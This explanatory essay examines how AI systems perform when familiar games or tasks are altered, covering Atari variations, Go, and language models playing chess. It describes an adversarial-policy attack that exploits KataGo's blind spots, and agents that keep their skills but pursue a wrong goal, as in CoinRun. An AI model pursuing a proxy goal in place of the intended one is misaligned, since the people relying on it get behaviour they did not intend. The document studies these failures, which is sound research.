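# How AI systems cope when a familiar game or task is changed

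## What counts as a changed task, and what would understanding predict?

Researchers usually measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score shows that the system can do those tasks in that form, but not that it can still do them after somebody alters a rule, a name or the size of the board. Researchers have run many experiments to test this. Some systems fail after changes that would barely slow a person down, while others cope, and results from 2026 have overturned some earlier claims about what AI systems cannot do. This matters because people want to rely on these systems outside the test, where cases rarely look exactly like the benchmark tasks.

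### Where the skill comes from

A language model is a system that developers train to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the model a stretch of it, and adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. After very many adjustments, the model can generate text one token at a time, which is also how it answers a question or chooses a move in a game. Any skill it has at chess comes from the rulebooks, game records and arguments about chess in its training data, since nobody programs the rules into it at this stage. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe two common further rounds of training, one on examples of instructions and replies, the other on people's ratings of the model's output.

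A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Many have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much of this reasoning they do, so the same model can get different scores at different settings.

Game programs often learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: actions that lead to reward become more likely. A simple program for tic-tac-toe keeps a table with one number for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Unfinished positions start at 0.5. The program plays thousands of games, mostly choosing the move with the highest number and now and then trying another one. As it plays, it shifts the number for an earlier position a little towards the number for the position that followed:

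V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one and α is a small fraction. If α is 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads to a won position, valued at 1, rises to 0.55. Over many games, the value of a win spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it. Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, so programs for such games use a neural network to estimate values from similar positions. Some also look ahead by trying out moves and replies.

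Both kinds of system depend on their training distribution, which is the range of cases in their training data and how often each occurs. A tic-tac-toe program that practised only against strong opponents has encountered sensible positions thousands of times but hardly any silly ones. A language model was trained on far more text about ordinary chess than about chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

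### Five ways to change tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns putting X and O on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. The game has only 765 different positions if rotations and reflections count as the same, so a program could store the right move for each one and never lose. As long as the game stays the same, nobody could tell that program from a player who understood the game.

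A disguised version of a game keeps its logical structure and changes only the description. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with the rows 2‑7‑6, 9‑5‑1 and 4‑3‑8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The number game is therefore equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A player who understood tic-tac-toe and could see the square should play it just as well. Without the square, they would have to notice the match, which a person could easily miss, or reason from the new rules.

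An unusual position leaves the rules and the description unchanged. Suppose X takes the top left corner and O replies badly in the top middle. X takes the centre, O has to block in the bottom right corner, and X takes the bottom left. X now threatens to complete both the left column and a diagonal, and O can block only one. A program that never practised against weak replies may estimate such a position poorly. A player who understood the game should still move legally, complete lines, block lines and look for double threats, since the rules contain everything needed to do so.

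Suppose we change tic-tac-toe so that three in a row loses. A player who understood the game would at least avoid completing a line while a safe move remained. A good player might also find that X can always avoid defeat by taking the centre and then answering each O in the cell directly opposite. Any line through the centre then has an O at one end, and any other line that X completes mirrors one that O has already completed, so O has already lost. But the centre is also a good opening in the ordinary game, so a program still playing by the old rule could pass a test that looked only at the first move. The experimenter therefore has to choose positions where the two rules call for different moves.

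In tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four grid where three in a row still wins, the first player can force a win. X marks one of the four inner cells. O's reply can interfere with that cell's row or its column but not both, so X takes the neighbouring inner cell in the untouched line and has two marks together with an empty cell at each end. O can block only one end. Stored openings from the small board no longer apply, and the game is no longer a draw with best play. But lines, blocks and double threats all carry over, so a player who understood them should find this win or something like it.

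Finally, the experimenter can keep the rules secret. The player sees a grid, marks cells and learns only how each game ended. Nobody could be expected to play the first game well, but a player with understanding should be able to work out the rule by guessing at it, choosing moves that would expose a wrong guess, and dropping the guess if they do. The score therefore has to reflect how many games or moves the player needed, because a final win rate doesn't distinguish a quick learner from a slow one.

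### The paired test

To measure how much a change affects performance, experimenters use a paired test, in which they give the same system the original and the changed version of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output under background conditions w. An ordinary test varies x and keeps w fixed, while a paired test of this kind varies w. When the task is addition, for example, w includes the number base. 14 + 17 makes 31 in base 10 and 32 in base 9, and the procedure is the same except that one carries at nine instead of ten. A system with a general skill at addition should do about equally well in either base, while a system that depends on remembered base-10 sums should do worse in base 9.

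The change in performance is usually measured as a drop in points (the original score minus the changed score) or as a ratio (the changed score divided by the original score). These measures can disagree about which model copes better. If one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 40% to 20%, the first loses more points (30 against 20) but keeps two thirds of its score, while the second keeps half. Guessing complicates both measures. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, random guessing would score about 50%, so the first model has gone from 40 points above chance to 10, even though its ratio is 0.67. It is safer to read both raw scores alongside either measure.

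A model's fall from 90% to 60% is easier to judge alongside people's scores on the same two tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people fall from 95% to 70%. Hardly anyone would conclude from that 25-point drop that they had never understood the original task. If their drop measures the added difficulty, then difficulty accounts for 25 of the model's 30 points and leaves 5 for any other explanation. Even that 5-point difference is weak evidence that the model coped worse than people did. The model's error rate rose fourfold, from 10% to 40%, while the people's rose sixfold, from 5% to 30%, so by that measure the change affected people more. With only 100 independent answers behind each of the four scores, chance alone could also easily produce a 5-point difference.

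The example shows why a fair test needs versions of equal difficulty. Wu and colleagues reason that if the two versions are equally hard, one can attribute the drop to the system's dependence on the familiar version. They concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average, so either could count as harder than base 10. Differences in length can be especially misleading. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks and about 60% of fifty-step tasks. The extra steps alone can therefore account for the whole 30-point fall, with no loss of skill at any single step.

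Testing people on the same task gives some idea of its difficulty, which nobody can calculate, but only if the experimenter reports who took the test and how long they had. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people may do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure but manage them with ample time to reason and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. The model should get the same allowance, so comparing unhurried people with a reasoning model at its lowest effort would be a poor comparison. People are also more used to the ordinary version, so any drop in their scores reflects both the difficulty of the changed version and their habits.

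The experimenter also has to check that the system read the question correctly. Wu and colleagues do this by asking a much easier question under the same changed conditions, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10). In reversed tic-tac-toe, one could show the model a finished board with three Xs in a row and ask who won. A model that answers "X" has not taken in the new rule, so its moves are weak evidence of its skill at the new game. This is still a failure, but a different one from understanding the rule and playing badly. A correct answer doesn't show that the model will keep following the new rule, because a model can state the rule and slip back into the old one five moves later.

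### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of psychologists' standard tests of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. These tests had been in print for years and were probably in the training data of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, so a good score might reflect memory of the wording.

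In a paired test, contamination raises the original score and so makes the drop larger. It is easy to confuse with a narrow skill, which can also cause a drop. A model that has memorised the answer to one published sum differs from a model that can do any sum, but only in base 10. Testing with fresh questions in the original form would separate the two. For example, if a model scored 90% on the published questions, 80% on fresh ones of the same kind and 60% on the changed version, memorisation might explain the first 10 points of the fall but not the other 20.

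The changed version can be contaminated as well. Programmers regularly use base 8 and base 16, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can never be certain how rare a given condition was in the training data. Once a changed test is online, later models may also train on it, which would make their success weaker evidence than the same success when the test came out.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

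People who argue about whether AI systems understand often mean different things by the word. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) uses the philosophers' zombie, an imagined being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. Anyone who denies that the zombie understands is making consciousness a condition of understanding. Paired tests can't settle whether a system understands in this sense, because the zombie would give the same answers as a person on every version of every task. Three other meanings are relevant to the experiments.

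The least demanding criterion for understanding is correct answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding through satisfactory answers across a whole scope of questions. If the scope were "what should I play here?" in ordinary tic-tac-toe, the stored list of 765 positions would pass, and a tester could check every entry. Most subjects are too large for that, so a tester can only sample, though the paper points out that an explanation given with an answer in effect covers many similar questions. A benchmark is such a sample, and its name can overstate what it measures. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) objects that labels such as "reading comprehension" assume that a high score requires humanlike understanding, which is the point in dispute.

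Requiring correct answers after a task changes is a stronger demand. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use the term "robust competence" for a stable and flexible ability to succeed across a variety of situations, and they say it matters for trust. Passengers have to decide whether to rely on a pilot, and patients on a doctor, after seeing little, if any, of that person's past performance, usually under routine conditions. When someone succeeds in routine cases but fails erratically as soon as the cases vary, we take that as evidence against understanding.

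Queloz and Beckmann nevertheless distinguish competence, which is a matter of behaviour, from understanding, which on their account is a mental model of how the parts of a subject fit together. This is the third meaning, a correct internal representation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that the system must be able to use its internal model, by some fixed procedure, to derive facts about the thing it represents. The paper often attributes understanding to the whole system, including the steps that turn a situation into input and output into a claim, rather than to the trained network alone. A tic-tac-toe player with understanding in this sense would have some internal record of the cells, marks and lines, and would use it to choose moves. A separate body of research examines whether models that predict correctly have such a world model.

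A failure after a change counts directly against robust competence but only indirectly against a correct internal representation, since a system might have one and still misread the instruction or stop working too soon. Keller and Eisenmann go further and object to inferring from particular failures that an ability is absent, because this treats abilities as all or nothing when even people have them in degrees. The objection seems right, but it applies to successes too. A program that plays reversed tic-tac-toe perfectly may have practised that game as well, and have a second list. That explanation is harder to believe if the program also copes with the number game, the odd positions and the four-by-four board without having practised any of them.

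## What happens to a game-playing program when its game changes?

Some of the clearest failures come from programs trained on a single game by reinforcement learning. In Pong, an old Atari video game, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer moves the opposing paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, so that paddle is usually at about the height of the ball. A program could therefore play well by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

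### Why training doesn't correct a wrong cue

In Pong, the program is rewarded for winning points, and a neural network chooses its moves from the screen image. Suppose the program moved its paddle up because the opponent's paddle was high. The ball was high too, so the program hit it and went on to win the point. Training then strengthens whatever in the network produced that move, including its response to the opponent's paddle.

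Training would weaken this habit only if it led to worse results than following the ball. Roughly speaking, training increases

average reward = Σ p(s) × r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all situations s, p(s) is how often a situation comes up in training, a is the program's move there and r(s, a) is the reward that follows. If the ball and the paddle call for the same move in every situation that comes up, the two habits earn exactly the same average reward. Any situation in which they call for different moves has p(s) = 0, so the program could get all of those wrong at no cost.

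This explains why a wrong cue can survive training, but not why a program would learn it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a stand-in for the real goal is often easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent reward.

A program's reliance on a wrong cue is also hard to spot from outside. Researchers can map which parts of the screen most affect a program's choices, and in Pong such maps highlight the ball and both paddles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives the false impression that the program uses all three correctly. Researchers have to change the game to find out what the program depends on.

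### Easier Atari games

Blüml and colleagues changed Pong, which is played to 21 points, so that the opponent's paddle froze whenever the ball was travelling towards the program. This makes the game no harder for a player who follows the ball. But a program trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, went from typically winning by 19 points to typically losing by 15.

The Pong test is one of many. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software with 50 variations of 16 Atari games, and by 2025 it offered more than 224 variations of 33 games. Since the games' source code is not public, the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game is running. Most of the variations should make the game easier or leave it about as hard, which removes one of the usual excuses for a drop. The programs trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each in most cases,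 or roughly 900 hours of play at normal speed. These are some of the typical scores before and after the change for three training methods:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the program | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
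| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys takes away some of the available points, so a lower score is expected. But the programs scored almost nothing, even though the fruit and the joey were still there and nothing was in the way. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to fight rather than to rescue the joey.

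The programs often fail, but not always. Two of the three in the table did far better in the easier version of Star Gunner, and IMPALA lost only a little in Pong. IMPALA's average across the changed games stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also gave to people. They offer guesses about why IMPALA copes better, but they didn't test them.

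The people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 as a test, and then played the changed version for 15. There were about 130 participants (the paper gives both 128 and 134), or eight or nine for each game. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. This supports the claim that most of the changes made the games easier, though the comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the changed version last, when they had practised most, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the programs had stopped learning. But practice effects can hardly explain why a program trained for hundreds of hours scores zero in Kangaroo when the danger is removed.

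### Learning the rules instead of the moves

One possible remedy is to give the program a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such programs. Changes of colour hardly affected them. For example, one program, which received simple masks showing the objects' positions, scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer. However, most changes to gameplay still caused large drops. The best of these programs, which chose its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

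Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, had earlier tried something more ambitious with Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Their program did not learn which move to make on which screen. It learned small rules of cause and effect, called schemas, about what happens next to each object. A schema applies when all of its conditions hold, for example that the ball is moving down and is just above the paddle, and it then predicts a change, such as the ball moving up. Several schemas can predict the same change, and one is enough:

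next state = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR … OR (no schema predicts a change, so the object stays as it is)

To choose a move, the program starts from a future reward and works backwards through the schemas to actions that would lead to it. If somebody puts a wall in the middle of the screen, the old schemas still hold and the program only has to make a new plan.

Kansky and colleagues compared the schema program with A3C, a standard method at the time, and gave one version of A3C the same kind of information about objects. After both had trained on ordinary layouts, they raised the paddle by a few pixels. The schema program scored 41 on average, against 11 for A3C with object information and 0.6 for A3C without it. With a wall in the middle, the scores were 35, 8 and 10, in the same order. In another test, some colours of brick gave a point and others took one away. The bricks that took points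 away appeared in random places during training, but filled one half of the brick wall in the test. The schema program tended to aim for the half that gave points, while A3C showed no preference.

The schema program clearly did better, but the results don't show how far A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues don't report its score in standard Breakout. A3C had also practised for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what Blüml and colleagues' programs had. Kansky and colleagues write that people have no trouble with such variations, but didn't test any. The schema program's task was also made easier because a separate system picked out the objects for it and nothing in the game happened at random. The experiment is better evidence that a correct set of rules carries over to a new layout than that a program can find such rules when it has to pick out the objects itself or deal with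 random events.

### The moved coin

The Kangaroo programs scored almost nothing, so it is hard to tell whether they had lost their skill or were using it for something else. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates a new layout for every level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and only the coin gave a reward. In the test, they put the coin in random places the character could reach.

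The program still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To find out which goal the program was pursuing, they made the end wall passable. A program that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there, but this one went straight through in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

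Someone looking only at the score could have missed this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent (a program that acts in an environment) trained on 100,000 levels. It picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. A character running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident, and the small difference might only reflect greater skill at staying alive. When the agent missed the coin, it kept going.

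### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program usually looks ahead as well. How much it looks ahead is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers for each move.

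The attackers kept the rules unchanged and looked for positions that KataGo handles badly. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go.

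Because that could be dismissed as a technicality, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo failed to predict. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo looked ahead using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original version of KataGo at 10 million visits, it still won 72% of games. Looking ahead helped KataGo, but far less than one would expect if its only problem were choosing moves with too little search.

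Even amateurs can beat the adversary. Human experts learned the ring trick and beat several superhuman programs with it. KataGo probably has this weakness because it rarely met such rings when playing against itself, so training did little to correct its mistakes about them. A person who lost a game this way would probably be on guard in the next one, but KataGo's network stayed fixed, so the adversary could use the same trick again and again.

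As a defence, KataGo's developer added such positions to the program's training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. An adversary trained further against the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits by building a larger, oblong ring. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made attacks harder. But KataGo seems to have learned more about particular rings than about rings in general, since the paper describes the new shapes as easy for a person to deal with.

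### People slow down too

Accounts of these failures often contrast them with human flexibility. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, an opinion piece, says that people can generalize, while AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, would be lost in a game it hadn't learned. People's results in the changed Atari games fit this picture, but an earlier experiment complicates it.

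In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They also made versions that looked different but worked the same way. They recruited 120 people for each version and told them only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

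People finished the original in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain blocks of colour replaced the pictures of objects, they took 4.3 minutes. When the pictures were misleading, with dangers shown as coins and ice cream, and ladders shown as fire, they took 6.1 minutes. Scattering dummy blocks over the platforms, so that players couldn't see where the real objects were, raised the time to 7.7 minutes. Hiding all of these cues at once raised it to 20 minutes, with about 40 deaths per player instead of 3. So many people gave up on that version that the experimenters had to increase the pay.

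A reinforcement learning program trained from scratch on a smaller version of the game was unaffected by most of these changes, which suggests that the new pictures hadn't simply made the screen harder to process. It took nearly twice as long only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The program had no expectations about keys or ladders for the new pictures to disrupt. It also needed far more practice than people did. In a similar but simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed around 4 million either way.

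Each person in Dubey and colleagues' study played only once, so it tested how fast people learn an unfamiliar game, not how well they adapt after practising another version. The study therefore doesn't show that people are as brittle as the Atari programs. It does undermine the claim that people simply generalize, as if this were a single ability that they have and programs lack. People bring years of experience with objects, ladders and danger, and that experience was still useful after most of the changes to the Atari games. A closer comparison would let people practise the version without any cues and then test them on an altered form of it, which neither study did.

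Prior knowledge can mislead people, much as the opponent's paddle misled the Pong programs. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Training on many versions

The main remedy is to train on many versions of a game instead of one. A program trained on only one level can succeed by memorising a sequence of key presses. Each extra level makes memorising harder, while a general skill such as jumping over gaps helps in all of them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, in which software generates the levels. In the standard test, a program trains on 200 levels in easy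 mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels drawn from the full range. The difference between its scores on the training levels and the new ones measures how much its skill depends on levels it has seen.

Training on a few hundred levels is not enough. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games for PPO and similar methods. More levels don't solve every problem. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin, because the layouts varied while the coin stayed at the right-hand end. The levels have to vary in a way that breaks the link between the reward and the wrong cue, which in this case was the coin's fixed position.

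When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their program went for it much more reliably. This could work because those levels make going for the coin slightly more rewarding than always running right. For example, in 1,000 levels with a reward of 10 for each coin, a program that always runs right and survives would get the coin in all 980 ordinary levels and, by accident, in perhaps half of the other 20, for an average reward of 9.9. A program that goes for the coin would average 10. The difference is only 1%, but without the 20 unusual levels there would be no difference for training to act on.

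How much variety a program needs depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each CoinRun level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but their program kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. The remedy is also limited because developers have to know or guess which link to break. The Pong programs' dependence on the opponent's paddle, for example, was a surprise, so developers would not have known to design training levels against it.

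Varied levels of one game also don't prepare a program for a different game. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports that Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that today's AI systems still struggle with games they have never seen. For programs that learn a single game, Blüml and colleagues recommend testing on variations that developers kept out of training. They also warn that as their own collection of variations becomes popular, programs may come to fit its particular changes, which would be another form of contamination.

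## Do language models keep to the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions?

KataGo's weak spot in Go was a kind of position it had rarely encountered in practice. Language models could have similar weak spots in chess, because people have written extensively about the standard openings, while most of the roughly 10⁴³ legal positions have never come up in any game. The same rules apply in every position (chess with altered rules is a separate test), so a player who chooses worse moves in an unfamiliar position should still make legal ones.

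In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested whether five language models keep to the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in autumn 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

### Three sets of positions

Each model received the same 1,500 positions, in three sets of 500. The first set contained openings that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. For the second set, the researchers made ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. These positions were new but still resembled the early part of a game. For the third, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random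 squares, then discarded illegal positions and those in which the game was already over.

The models received each position as a line of text in a standard notation called FEN, which lists the board row by row. For example, 4k2r is a row with four empty squares, a black king, two more empty squares and a black rook. The prompt asked for the strongest move and a short reason, and banned outside tools. Every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 also ran at moderate effort.

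### Illegal moves

At the lowest setting, every model made more illegal moves in each set than in the one before. The models gave their moves in two notations, and the GPT figures here come from the second.

| Model at its lowest reasoning setting | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
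| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's 72% illegal-move rate probably overstates its trouble with the rules. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 positions with randomly placed pieces, Claude began by reasoning in prose, which the prompt didn't allow, and was cut off at the limit. Nearly all of those answers contained no legal move, so they counted as illegal. Among the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal. That figure may be too low, since the positions it leaves out may have been unusually hard. Even if all 200 cut-off answers had ended with a legal move, Claude's rate would have been about 33%, still roughly twice its rate after random moves.

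Notation also causes some of the errors. Standard chess notation gives the piece and its destination, as in Nf6 for a knight move to f6. A move in this notation counted as illegal if it was ambiguous, for instance if either of two knights could have made it. The second notation gives the starting and finishing squares, as in g8f6. Reading GPT-5's moves this way lowered its illegal-move rate from about 29% to 21% after random moves, and from at least 70% to 65% with randomly placed pieces. The rate still rose from one set of positions to the next. Pleiss and colleagues report this check only for the GPT models. It could hardly have helped with Claude's cut-off answers, since most of them ended before naming a move.

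A bigger problem is that randomly placed pieces make it harder to find a legal move. When a player's king is under attack (in check), the player must end the attack immediately, so most of the usual moves become illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, but in only 0.4% of the common openings. In one example where White was in check, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, and both moves left the king under attack. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random set. In the common openings, a model that never checked whether its king was under attack would make few illegal moves as a result. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' claim that legality is no harder to determine when the pieces are placed at random.

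The positions after random moves are a cleaner test, because the player was in check in only 17 of the 500. Claude made 85 illegal moves in these positions, compared with 11 in the common openings, and in at least 68 of the 85 cases the player was not already in check. Gemini made 41, compared with 1 in the openings. The player also had more legal moves, 31 on average rather than 26, which should have made it easier to find one. So at their lowest settings, these models broke the rules more often on boards that were merely less familiar.

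It is less clear whether the models misapplied the rules or misread the board. Models process common text as a few long tokens and rare text as many short ones, so the FEN line for an odd position may be harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues didn't try another way of presenting the board. They argue that a system with a robust grasp of chess should cope with unfamiliar strings. That is a reasonable demand on the whole system, but misreading the board requires a different remedy from not knowing how a bishop moves.

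The researchers didn't test people on these positions either. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which expert and novice players looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. The players were slower with letters, but their error rate stayed below 1%. This fits the idea that people take longer on strange boards instead of breaking the rules. However, detecting a check is much simpler than finding a move on a board with 20 scattered pieces.

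### How good were the moves?

To measure the quality of the moves, Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Stockfish values a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is how much it worsens the player's position, with an upper limit of 1,000:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

The best move has a loss of 0. A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the best move, while one with a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

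Because of that penalty, the average loss largely repeats the illegal-move rate wherever illegal moves are frequent. With randomly placed pieces, 65% of GPT-5's moves at minimal effort were illegal and the rest lost 537 centipawns on average, so its overall average was

0.65 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 537 = 838

and illegal moves contributed 650 of the 838. This also explains why the GPT models, at their lowest settings, usually did worse than a program that picks a legal move at random. That program never pays the penalty. The one exception was GPT-5 in the common openings.

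Counting only legal moves gives a better idea of the models' judgement. In the common openings, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost an average of 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the random program's loss. With randomly placed pieces, none of the GPT models beat the random program. The comparison is a little uneven because a model's average covers only the positions where it found a legal move, while the random program's average covers every position.

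The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and gave it two seconds per position. It made no illegal moves and lost only 25 centipawns on average. But its average loss was about 14 times as high in its worst set as in its best (54 against 4), not far from the ratio of 16 that the researchers found for GPT-5 at minimal effort. Leela never studied human games, so a ratio this large can arise without memory of human openings. Good moves may be harder for anyone to find on a random board, or Leela may also have had little practice with such boards. The researchers therefore regard legality as stronger evidence than move quality, since an unfamiliar position may require more difficult calculation but doesn't change the rules.

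### What more reasoning did for GPT-5

GPT-5 played much better with moderate effort than with minimal effort. Each pair of numbers in the table shows minimal effort first, then moderate effort, again using the second notation.

| GPT-5 | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 3% → 0% | 21% → 0% | 65% → 12% |
| Average loss in centipawns | 56 → 9 | 441 → 70 | 838 → 287 |
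| Average loss of legal moves only | 26 → 9 | 292 → 70 | 537 → 186 |
| Tokens per position at moderate effort | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. They divide the percentage fall in average loss by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. The fall per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% in the common openings, 7.2% after random moves and only 3.8% with randomly placed pieces.

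The conclusion that reasoning helps less per token in unfamiliar positions depends heavily on measuring the improvement in percentages. Moderate reasoning effort reduced the loss per move by 46 centipawns in common openings, 371 after random moves and 551 with randomly placed pieces. That is about 13, 31 and 33 centipawns per 1,000 tokens, so by this measure reasoning helps most with randomly placed pieces and least in common openings. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so dividing the percentage reduction by the number of tokens makes reasoning look less useful in positions that take longer to work through.

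Even without dividing by tokens, the largest percentage fall came after random moves, in positions that aren't in the database, rather than in the familiar openings. Among legal moves alone, the loss fell by 65% in the common openings, 76% after random moves and 65% with randomly placed pieces, although the averages before and after cover somewhat different positions. If reasoning worked mainly by retrieving memorised chess, it should help most in the openings, but by this measure it didn't.

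Absolute gains are also biased, because there is more room to improve where the first attempt was very poor. With reasoning, the ratio between the averages for randomly placed pieces and common openings, which is the researchers' preferred measure, rose from about 16 to about 25, while the difference between those averages fell from almost 800 centipawns to less than 300. Neither measure can show whether GPT-5 was remembering or calculating.

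With randomly placed pieces, GPT-5 at moderate effort still made an illegal move in 21.9% of the positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. These failures are hard to excuse, because checking whether a move leaves the king under attack takes a few steps and no strategic skill, and GPT-5 was generating about 17,000 tokens per position, which the researchers estimate is about 50 pages.

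Pleiss and colleagues argue that progress is slowing, because the average loss fell by 33% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but only by 14% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The 14% figure is for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so it leaves out most of what reasoning adds. At moderate effort, GPT-5's average loss was 72% lower than at minimal effort.

### Models trained specially on chess

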